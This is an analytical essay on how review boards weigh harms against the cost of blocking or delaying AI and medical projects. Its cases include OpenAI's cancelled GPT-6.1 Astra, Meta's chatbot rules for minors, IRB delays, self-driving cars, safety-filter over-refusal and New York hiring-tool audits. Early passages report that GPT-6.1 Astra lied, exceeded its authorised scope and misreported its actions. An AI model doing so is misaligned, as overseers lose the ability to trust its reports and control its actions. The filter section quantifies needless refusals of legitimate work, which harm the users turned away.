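Later documents contain evidence of some of this. The October 2025 addendum covers an incremental update of the sort OpenAI used to make quietly, although OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after the update. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, which resembles the promised alpha phase but with partners instead of public volunteers. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could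 block even internal use of the model.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI gave up a model people had expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In early 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

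The promise about qualitative signals is harder to check. GPT-6.1 Astra had bad scores, so we can't infer from its cancellation what OpenAI would do if the scores were good but a tester was uneasy. A company has little reason to announce that it delayed a product over a hunch, so outsiders may never hear of such a case.

Companies sometimes release a model despite worse scores. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than the previous model on its internal coding tasks, meaning it more often acted against what people wanted. Nearly all of these cases were minor, and the company released the model, which may well have been reasonable.

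OpenAI gave explanations for two other disappointing GPT-5.5 results. Both may be right, but it had confirmed only the first when the system card came out. The model's score on hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. Staff investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policies allow. The model also seemed to fabricate facts more often in ordinary chats. OpenAI suspected a false alarm caused by the way it removes personal details from the test conversations, and said it would investigate further.

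One remedy for overridden warnings is to let any uneasy tester block a launch. This would have stopped the April update, but it would also stop many good ones. Suppose ten testers each feel uneasy about 5% of good updates, independently. At least one of them will then object to about 40% of the good updates. Requiring two objections lowers this to about 9%, but the company then misses problems that only one tester notices.

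A better rule is that one tester's unease triggers a short investigation with a deadline. The tester picks out the replies that felt wrong, and a colleague writes a few dozen prompts to provoke more of them. In April 2025, for example, they could have given the old and new models the same terrible business plans and counted how often each model praised them. This would have taken perhaps a day. If the investigation is inconclusive, a named person decides whether to launch and writes down why.

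With ten testers like these, about 40% of good updates would wait a day or two, a delay most companies could accept. A less obvious problem arises if the testers notice that every doubt creates work for their colleagues and start keeping doubts to themselves. It helps to log all doubts before launch, including those that led nowhere. After a year or two, the company will be able to tell from the log whose hunches are worth a delay.

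### Reviewers saw the harm and accepted it

*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Reuters, 14 August 2025) revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots.

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes what the rules allowed. A chatbot could have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and praise a child's body, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the article said the claim was untrue.

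Whoever wrote these examples and sorted them into acceptable and unacceptable ones had thought about where the line should be, so a missing test can't explain this. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, approved it. Reuters identified the approvers only by their functions.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged and declined to share the updated document.

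Meta argued in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* that the passages came from hundreds of examples and notes by teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". It said these were separate from its policies, which prohibit sexualizing children.

If Meta's defence is right, the approvers signed a document whose examples contradicted the company's own policies, probably without reading those examples closely. If it's wrong, they read the examples and accepted them. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. The difference matters less for the chatbots' behaviour than Meta implies, because a contractor rating a reply will probably follow the nearest example rather than a general policy stated elsewhere.

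Meta said the passages about children broke its own standard, so the reviewers who approved them missed a problem. Approving the paragraph on race may instead reflect a disagreement about values. Meta had no comment on that paragraph, and the document made a deliberate exception to the ban on hate speech for statements that demean people by race.

### Why several approvals were not several checks

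Suppose three departments each catch 70% of the serious problems in a document. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of the problems will get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if 20% of the problems are ones no department would catch, at least 20% will get through, however many departments sign off.

Departments can all miss the same problem even when each does its own job well. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that the legal questions about what chatbots produce are unsettled, but that a company generating such material is morally different from letting a user post it. A lawyer could therefore truthfully report that no law clearly prohibits a passage. An engineer could confirm that contractors will understand it, and a policy specialist that it fits the company's position on free expression. All three could do this without asking whether a chatbot should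 talk to a child that way.

At Meta, the chief ethicist was presumably responsible for that question, perhaps along with child-safety specialists on the policy staff. Meta hasn't said what it asked each of them to check.

Approvers also rely on each other. A lawyer who sees the ethicist's name on a document may assume that the ethics have been dealt with, while the ethicist may assume that the lawyers would have stopped anything dangerous to children. There is no direct evidence that this happened at Meta, but the length of the document makes it likely. Its 200 pages would take ten hours to read at three minutes a page, so a busy executive has good reason to read only the summary and trust the other approvers.

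Pressure from senior executives can lead every department to make the same mistake. According to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded staff in 2023 for making the company's chatbots too cautious, and that Meta then loosened its limits on them. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general describe a separate decision at Meta. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions after safety staff had explicitly warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls.

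Staff had also objected to romantic characters under 18 that adults could talk to. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating them was not "advisable or defensible", in a message quoted by The Western Journal. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. If the filing is accurate, the safety staff did their job, and a warning from a fourth or fifth department would probably have made no difference.

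The remedy depends on whether the approvers overlooked the harm or knew about it. If they overlooked it, the company should give each approver a different question and collect written answers before the approvers see one another's. Each dangerous subject, such as everything involving children, should have a responsible expert who reads every example on it and has the power to refuse approval. This takes many hours of expert time and will cause some needless blocks. A cautious child-safety specialist might refuse a chatbot that answers teenagers' questions about puberty.

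If the approvers knew about the harm and accepted it, someone who doesn't share the company's assumptions or its interest in the outcome needs to review the contested examples. Publishing the rules would open them to the most outside scrutiny, because anyone could object before they leaked to a journalist. But it would also help people evade them, and a rulebook full of hard cases looks terrible when quoted in excerpts, even if each ruling is defensible. A company that fears bad press may stop writing examples down, which leaves its contractors to guess.

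Showing the examples confidentially to a few outside child-protection experts avoids most of these drawbacks. The company can still ignore the experts, so it should at least have to record which objections it rejected and who rejected them.

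## How cautious to be, and what it costs to block a good system

Extra tests, vetoes and outside experts all reduce the number of harms a review board misses, but they also stop or delay some good systems. The board has to decide how many good systems it will block to prevent one harm. If it doesn't, its members will probably favour whichever mistake is less likely to get them into trouble.

### Why reviewers lean towards caution

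Harmful products draw complaints and needless blocks rarely do, so reviewers get more blame for a bad approval than for a bad refusal.

American research ethics committees had another reason to be careful, because the government could shut down studies. Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* describes how, around 2000, a genetics researcher sent study participants a family-history questionnaire. One participant's father complained that he had never consented to the use of his own genetic information. The government shut down the study and more than a thousand others, some of which had little or nothing to do with genetics. Greg Koski, who took over the federal office that oversees these committees just after the shutdowns, wrote that they had created "a climate of fear". He thought the caution that followed often impeded research without protecting participants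 any better. The government imposed these sanctions for violations or possible violations, so a committee did not risk them by being slow.

Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Science Is the Thing* that American institutional review boards (IRBs) now try to eliminate all risk and forestall any criticism of their institutions. They are researchers writing partly about their own disputes with IRBs, and they picked cases that illustrate their argument, so the article doesn't show how common this behaviour is. Even so, the boards' conduct in some of the cases is hard to defend. When Morris asked Yale's board to approve a replacement for an old PET scanner, a reviewer warned him that he would need another committee's permission if he also replaced an MRI scanner, which he had not proposed to do.

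People who stand to lose from a delay sometimes speak publicly. Jake Seliger, a 39-year-old with terminal cancer, told Undark he was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles could hold up trials he might join. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra also made the news because people were already waiting for it, but most blocked projects have no one waiting for them.

Companies that reward launches push their reviewers the other way, towards approval.

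### The break-even rule

Research codes require a study's benefits to outweigh its risks, but *Making Risk-Benefit Assessments of Medical Research Protocols* points out that they give almost no guidance on how to weigh the two. A simple calculation is a reasonable start.

Suppose a project is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, approving it does harm H. If it isn't, approving it does good B. Blocking it does neither, which we can count as zero. The average result of approving is then

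(1 − p) × B − p × H

The board should block the project when this is negative. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

Block when p > B / (B + H)

If B is 2 and H is 18, the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. At that risk, the expected good (0.9 × 2) and the expected harm (0.1 × 18) are both 1.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the units don't matter as long as both use the same ones.

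A board that follows the rule will block projects with a 15% risk of serious harm, and about 85 of every 100 such projects would have caused no serious harm. So a long list of needless blocks doesn't prove that a board is too cautious, because that also depends on how bad the other 15 would have been.

B and H should measure the difference that approval makes. If the supermarket's managers already discriminate against older applicants, a hiring tool that discriminates a little less is an improvement, even though a reviewer who looks only at the tool will find age bias.

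Nobody knows p to the nearest percent, and people will argue about B and H, but the board can still use the rule in reverse to work out how large the harm must be to justify a refusal. Suppose a reviewer wants to refuse the tool but puts the risk of serious harm at only 2%. Refusal makes sense only if that harm would be at least 49 times as large as the benefit. The reviewer may well believe that, and the board can then discuss whether it is true.

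### Adding the cost of delay

Boards often ask for more work instead of refusing a project outright, as the Stanford board did with 16 of its first 41. The cost of waiting is roughly

Cost of delay = benefit per month × months lost

Suppose the benefit of 2 accrues evenly over two years, until a newer product replaces this one. Each month then provides about 0.083, so a three-month test reduces the benefit of a good project by 0.25. Suppose also that the test detects half of the harmful projects and never flags a good one.

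The test is worth the wait when the harm it is expected to prevent (p × 0.5 × 18) exceeds the expected loss from delay ((1 − p) × 0.25), which happens when p is above about 2.7%. If the test finds nothing, half of the original risk remains and 1.75 of the benefit is left. Testing and then approving is better than refusing immediately if p is below about 16%.

| Risk of serious harm before the test | Best choice |
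|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | Approve now |
| 2.7% to 16% | Test for three months, approve if nothing turns up |
| Above 16% | Refuse, or find a better test |

Without the test, the board had a single threshold at 10%. The test creates a middle range around that threshold, where the board should wait for the result before deciding on some projects it would have approved and some it would have refused. False alarms would narrow that range.

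In practice, the harm from a delay doesn't always grow by the same amount each month. In 2006 Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning experiment at Indiana University so that his students could watch. The IRB asked, among other things, how he would obtain consent from himself. Its approval came after the semester had ended, so the students missed the demonstration. Similarly, a flood-warning system approved a week after the rainy season ends is of little use until the next one. Reviewers should ask early whether a project has a date after which approval is worth much less.

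### Irreversible harm, and harm to other people

The calculation above assumes that a harmful project does all of its damage. The main argument for a pilot is that a company that monitors the product can withdraw it early, which greatly raises the break-even risk. Suppose the harm of 18 builds up evenly over two years, or 0.75 a month, and the company notices and withdraws the product after two months. The harm is then only 1.5, and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 57%.

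Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't take them back. Good monitoring would reveal the damage but not stop it. If reviewers refuse to allow publication, they can usually reverse that decision the next year. This difference is a reason to wait when the two options look about equal and more information is coming.

The rule also relies on the gains from many good projects outweighing the losses from a few bad ones. This fails when a single loss could be too large for later gains to make up for. For a project that might help someone start a pandemic, a board needs a fixed limit on the risk it will accept, however large the benefit.

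Blocks can do irreversible harm too. A patient who dies while waiting for a treatment gets nothing from its approval a year later.

Another problem with the rule is that it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* discusses two economists' estimate of the effects of faster drug review in the United States. They put the benefit at $18–31 billion and the cost at 55,600 life-years, worth $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the highest cost, and they concluded that the programme was a good thing. The post objects that some people lose their lives so that others can gain. The same objection applies to the hiring tool, which saves the managers time while older applicants lose the jobs.

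One way to handle this is to limit how much harm any one group may suffer, and to apply the break-even rule only to projects within that limit. Setting the limit requires a judgement about fairness, which this kind of calculation cannot supply.

### Counting lives lost to ethics review

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by delay concerns ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988. It tested whether aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, could save heart-attack patients. According to Undark, the United States had about 20,000 eligible patients a month but enrolled an average of only 12. Britain, which did not use a lengthy consent form, enrolled 180 a month. Harvard's IRB had approved a four-page consent form for patients receiving emergency care for a heart attack. Rory Collins, who led the trial, concluded that the American consent process had caused about 10,000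 unnecessary deaths.

Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, and his co-author Carl Schneider later produced a more careful estimate. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their formula in the Medical Journal of Australia before arguing against the use that critics have made of it:

Lives lost = patients per month × reduction in mortality × months of delay × uptake

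6,538 = 19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75%

(The rounded figures multiply to 6,597. A reduction of 5.55% gives the published total.)

If every patient received the treatment, it would save about 1,100 lives a month. Adjusting for uptake lowers this to about 825, because not all doctors adopt a new treatment and some patients were already getting it. At that rate, eight months of delay means about 6,500 more deaths. This calculation uses the cost-of-delay formula above, with lives as the unit.

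The multiplication is correct, but the eight-month figure is open to question. Whitney and Schneider attributed the gap in enrolment to American consent rules, but other differences between the two countries, such as doctors' willingness to have treatment assigned in a trial, could explain part of it.

Hunter objects that researchers are morally required to get informed consent whether or not a committee makes them. On this view, only procedural delays, such as waiting for a committee to meet, count against ethics review. That is a good reason not to blame the committees for the whole eight months. But if asking for consent slowed the trial, patients still died as a result, though we might decide that consent justified the delay. A four-page form for someone having a heart attack is also much harder to justify than a short explanation, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

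He also points out that ISIS-2 is an unusually favourable case, because the treatment worked and heart attacks are common. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged this, and it means the total loss from delays can't be calculated by multiplying 6,538 by the number of trials. Before a trial starts, nobody knows whether the treatment works. If one trial in 20 had a result as valuable as ISIS-2's and the rest had no value, the expected loss from the same delay would be about 330 lives per trial.

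Hunter thinks a different objection is more important. Researchers work on other projects while a committee deliberates, so the total amount of research stays about the same, and presumably so does the number of lives it saves.

I think this is the weakest of his objections. If a laboratory finishes one study a month and review adds three months to every study, it can still finish one a month, but each result arrives three months later, too late for patients who die in the meantime. The objection holds for a study that would have waited those three months anyway because the researchers were busy. It has little bearing on ISIS-2, where the delay came from slow enrolment in a trial that was already running.

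As an illustration, Hunter scales the estimate to 77 days, the average time applications spent in review in New South Wales in 2012, and gets 2,087 lives. This combines an Australian delay with an American number of patients, so it is not an estimate of Australian deaths.

Whitney and Schneider's method is therefore sound for a single project with a known benefit and a known delay. We can't use it to judge whether ethics review as a whole does more harm than good, because that also requires an estimate of the harm that review prevents. Hunter concedes that the evidence that review prevents harm is weak and mostly indirect. One study of committees' decision letters found that most of the harms the committees identified were relatively minor. In a separate commentary, Whitney calls deaths during the wait for better treatments the IRB system's "greatest error". Hunter thinks the losses are far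 smaller but agrees that some lives may be lost. He wants to remove delays that don't improve decisions, starting with reviews of the same study by several committees.

### Waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise the same problem in AI. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND used a model to compare policies across 500 possible futures. Two of those futures illustrate the argument.

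In the early-release scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles travelled. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.

In the other scenario, regulators wait until the cars are almost perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars reach the 80% share in only 30 years. But by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than if regulators had not waited.

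Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long run in all 500 futures modeled, and over the short run in most of them. These results depend on the model's assumptions. An important one is that cars learn from experience on the road, so wider use makes them safer sooner. If they could learn as quickly in simulators or with small test fleets, waiting would cause fewer extra deaths.

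The model also takes the cars' safety at launch as given. It shows how good a car must be before release is worthwhile, but a regulator has to decide how sure to be that the car really is that good. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell. She also thought a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right policy was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

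*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read Waymo's crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

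Judging crashes from short written reports is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The injury comparison is harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but based on only two crashes. The study excluded motorways, and its results don't apply to other companies.

Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, are even better. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 3 instead of 58. Waymo chose the methods and admits that no perfect comparison exists, but outsiders can check much of the work because it uses crash reports that the government requires and publishes.

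By either count, these cars are much safer than the ones RAND imagined at launch. A regulator who had insisted on 90% before allowing any driverless taxis would have prevented the driving that produced this evidence. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. A test fleet could take decades to drive that far.

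But Kalra was right about the danger of a backlash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues recount that each crash was enough to end the company's driverless programme. Reviewers should include the risk of a backlash in H, since a bad release can also deprive the public of the benefits of later, better ones.

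### What Google, IBM and Microsoft refused or restricted

Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports on interviews Reuters held that year with the AI ethics chiefs of three large companies about projects they had stopped or limited.

In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud unit to build an AI system to help it decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until such concerns could be resolved.

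The worry was reasonable, but a lender without AI still has to decide who gets a loan, and its existing method may discriminate as well. The client thought AI would judge creditworthiness better than other methods. If the client was right, the refusal left some people without loans they could have repaid. The story includes no comparison of the two methods, so we can't tell whether this was a needless block. The ban also had no end date and no stated test that a future system could pass.

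A panel of senior Google executives and engineers also held back new services that infer emotions from faces, partly because facial cues relate to feelings differently across cultures. If the tool can't do what its buyers want, B is small, and blocking it does little harm.

IBM's board made a similar judgement early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a client asked for facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would be good enough and intrude less on privacy. This is the easiest refusal in the story to defend, because the board considered what the client would do instead. Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service.

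Microsoft had software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore the speech of people with impairments, but it could also help someone fake a politician's words. A panel debated it for more than two years before the full release in February 2021. Microsoft required customers to verify that the person whose voice they copied had consented, and a team that included staff trained in the company's policy had to approve purchases.

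The harm from the delay is easy to put into the formula. If 1,000 people at any one time would have used the software to speak in their own voice, they lost 24,000 person-months of speech over two years of debate. We don't know how many people would have used it, or how much fraud the delay prevented.

Microsoft has kept the restrictions as the technology has improved. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* describes a model that can copy a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, but customers must apply for access first. Customers must also register to use the older custom voice product, and may use it only for certain purposes, according to Microsoft's *Limited Access* page. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer in May that approval typically takes one to two weeks and sometimes longer. That is a much smaller burden than two years, but it falls on every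 customer, including a speech therapist with an obviously good purpose.

### When a filter does the blocking

Safety filters on AI models make the same kind of decision as a review board, but for each request. Many more requests are harmless than harmful, so most of what even an accurate filter blocks is legitimate work.

Suppose one in 10,000 biology questions to a chatbot comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter blocks 99% of those questions and 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million questions, it will block 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 from students, doctors and researchers. A blocked question has about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

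The break-even rule justifies these refusals if the harm from a dangerous answer is more than about 100 times the benefit of a legitimate one. Detailed help with a biological weapon clearly meets that threshold. But H includes only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the answer is in standard textbooks, H is small because refusing barely slows the attacker, and the refusal still annoys the student.

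Computer security is harder because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing, such as a list of the flaws in a program. If a filter blocks the request, the defender may leave the flaws unfixed, while the attacker can try another model. The filter can then make people less safe, even if each refusal looks prudent.

Checking who is asking, as Microsoft does with voices, can reduce needless blocks. Suppose that among staff at approved laboratories, only one biology question in a million is dangerous. With the same filter, about one refusal in 10,000 would stop an attack. To justify keeping the filter on for these staff, the harm from an attack would have to be more than 10,000 times the benefit of answering a legitimate question. A recipe for a pandemic virus might still meet that standard, but most laboratory questions wouldn't. But independent researchers may struggle to prove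 who they are, and attackers can steal approved accounts.

Developers can measure how often a safety filter refuses legitimate questions. They could collect a month of ordinary questions from working biologists and security engineers, run the filter on those questions and count the refusals. Reviewers should ask for this number alongside the filter's score on dangerous requests.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

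Conditions are usually the best alternative to blocking a system when some of its uses are dangerous and others are beneficial. Microsoft's consent rule, for example, makes it harder to copy a politician's voice but still lets patients copy their own. Conditions are less useful when nobody can check that they are met, or when the harm comes from the system's ordinary use. Boards can also impose too many of them. *Science Is the Thing* proposes a code for IRBs that includes limits on how far a board may go to reduce risk. A company could similarly require reviewers to name the harm that each condition prevents.

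When a board refuses a system, it should set a date to reconsider and describe the evidence that would change its decision. Google's committee could have offered to reconsider credit scoring once a system had approved equally creditworthy applicants at similar rates across racial groups, when tested on new data. The sales team and the engineers would then have had a goal to work towards.

Time limits deal with delay more directly, but they should exclude time the board spends waiting for the developers. Otherwise developers could send incomplete answers and let the time run out. The 77 days that Hunter reports for New South Wales consist of 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making changes.

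If a review board misses its deadline, automatic approval is acceptable for a project with small, reversible risks. A more dangerous project should go to a named senior person who must decide within a few days, because automatic refusal would let the board block a project by ignoring it.

Fast tracks save the most time when many projects are alike. American rules allow lighter review for research with "minimal risk", but Undark reports that institutional review boards disagree about what qualifies, even for a simple blood draw. Robert Klitzman, who directs Columbia University's bioethics master's programme, wants the regulations to specify what does. A company can do this by publishing a list of examples and updating it whenever a random check finds a risky project on the fast track. Klitzman also sees merit in a central government board, an approach that New Zealand and the United Kingdom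 take. But bioethicist Emma Tumilty points out that local boards may know things a central one doesn't, for instance about reproductive research in Texas as opposed to Massachusetts.

Appeals can correct needless blocks, but they are biased toward approval. When a board blocks a project, the developer has a strong reason to appeal, but the people an approved project will harm usually don't know about it yet. If only developers can appeal, the process will reverse some needless blocks but no harmful approvals, and it will probably add a few harmful approvals. Reviewers who disagreed with an approval should therefore be able to appeal too, and people who took no part in the original decision should hear both kinds of appeal.

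## Checking whether developers changed the system or only the paperwork

A board that refuses a project usually explains why, and developers learn from the explanation what to write next time. Suppose the supermarket's hiring team writes on its form that store managers will "rely on" the tool's scores, and the board objects. The next team writes that managers will "consider" the scores, and the board approves. Within a year every form in the company uses the word "consider", but managers still interview the top-scoring fifth of applicants, as they did before.

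Developers also learn from review how to build better systems. A team that once had to remove graduation dates from its data will probably leave them out of its next tool. So if a company's approval rate rises from 60% to 90% over two years, the rate alone doesn't show whether its developers are building better systems or just filling out the forms better. Quick feedback speeds up both kinds of learning, and Meta's questionnaire returns its decision instantly.

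Reviewers can tell honest learning from gaming by checking whether the system, its data or its use changed after they objected. The supermarket's reviewers can run 500 old applications through the old and new versions of the tool. If all 500 scores are identical, the tool is the same, even if the new form describes it differently. They can also check for a change in use by looking at who gets interviewed. If managers now read the applications themselves, they will sometimes interview people with middling scores.

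A team may resubmit an unchanged project with a better explanation because the board misunderstood it the first time. Approving it then corrects a needless block, but the new explanation should contain a fact that the reviewers lacked and can check. A team can also make real changes that don't address the objection. If it makes the tool faster and retrains it on newer applications, it has changed both the system and the data, but older applicants may still do as badly as before.

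### When a score becomes a target

Test scores have the same problem. A score is informative as long as the easiest way to get a good one is to build a good system. Once a launch depends on the score, developers look for easier ways, and some find them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The effect is worst near a pass mark, where a small adjustment changes the verdict.

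Official measurements can be biased even if nobody falsifies them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, cites research in which scientists found evidence of bias in official air-quality readings where local politicians could influence the placement of monitors.

The New York law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and outsiders have since checked both the employers and the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each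 later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor has to calculate *impact ratios*, using a formula from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

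The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. In the department's example, the rate is 51.7% for white applicants (412 of 797) and 43.6% for Black applicants (170 of 390), so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.84. The auditor calculates these rates and ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. The rule doesn't prove or disprove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer therefore has to publish its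 ratio even though a low one, which doesn't violate Local Law 144, might create legal trouble under another law.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rule, that means the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
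- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's decisions.

The employer applies this test to itself. Because the test depends on how the employer makes decisions, two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit.

Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, a manager's rating 30% and experience 30%. The law applies because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs the manager's rating, so the employer can drop the audit. This small change would hardly help an applicant whom the tool treats unfairly.

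The new weights may also exist only on paper. A reviewer can check this by comparing scores with decisions. If nearly everyone in the top fifth by score gets an interview and nearly nobody else does, managers are probably still following the score. Their own ratings might agree with it, but the reviewer can easily test that if the managers recorded their ratings before seeing the score.

### The search for posted audits

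For the study *Null Compliance*, researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute trained 155 students in autumn 2023 to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates, but only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

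The study doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it prefers not to publish, or have posted one where the students didn't find it. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider sees no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether there is a violation. Because they couldn't tell how many employers were required to comply, they could only count the ones that did.

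They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some were presumably right, but there is no formal way to challenge the ones that weren't.

The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouse or shop jobs. They also date from the law's first months, when some employers may not have heard of it.

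Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and taken it down before the students began.

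Selective posting could produce such a pattern even if the tools were poor. Suppose 200 employers get audits and half get bad results. If 20 of the 100 with good results post them, but only one of the 100 with bad results does, the public sees 21 audits, 20 of them good. The researchers could not prove that this had happened. Some employers may also have dropped a tool after a bad result, as the law's supporters hoped.

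An employer has a motive to keep a bad audit private, because publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A discrimination suit can cost far more than the highest possible fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The federal part of that threat may have weakened since. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against practices with discriminatory effects. Employers still face private suits and state laws. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 uses a different incentive. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the law requires no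 bias audit, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, though not to publish the results.

One company told the researchers that it uses automated hiring tools but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York. This is a real change for applicants to those jobs, but applicants elsewhere get the same tool as before. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered, so a posted audit doesn't show that an employer accepts that the law applies.

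The researchers suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting the audits in one public place. Those two changes would remove most of the uncertainty, but would also require some pointless audits of employers who barely look at the scores. The researchers also raise the idea of a minimum ratio, which is riskier. It would stop honest employers from using the worst tools, but it would give everyone with a result just below it, such as 0.78, a new reason to adjust the numbers.

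### What a good ratio can hide

The department allows an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The 18 posted audits in *Null Compliance* included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor.

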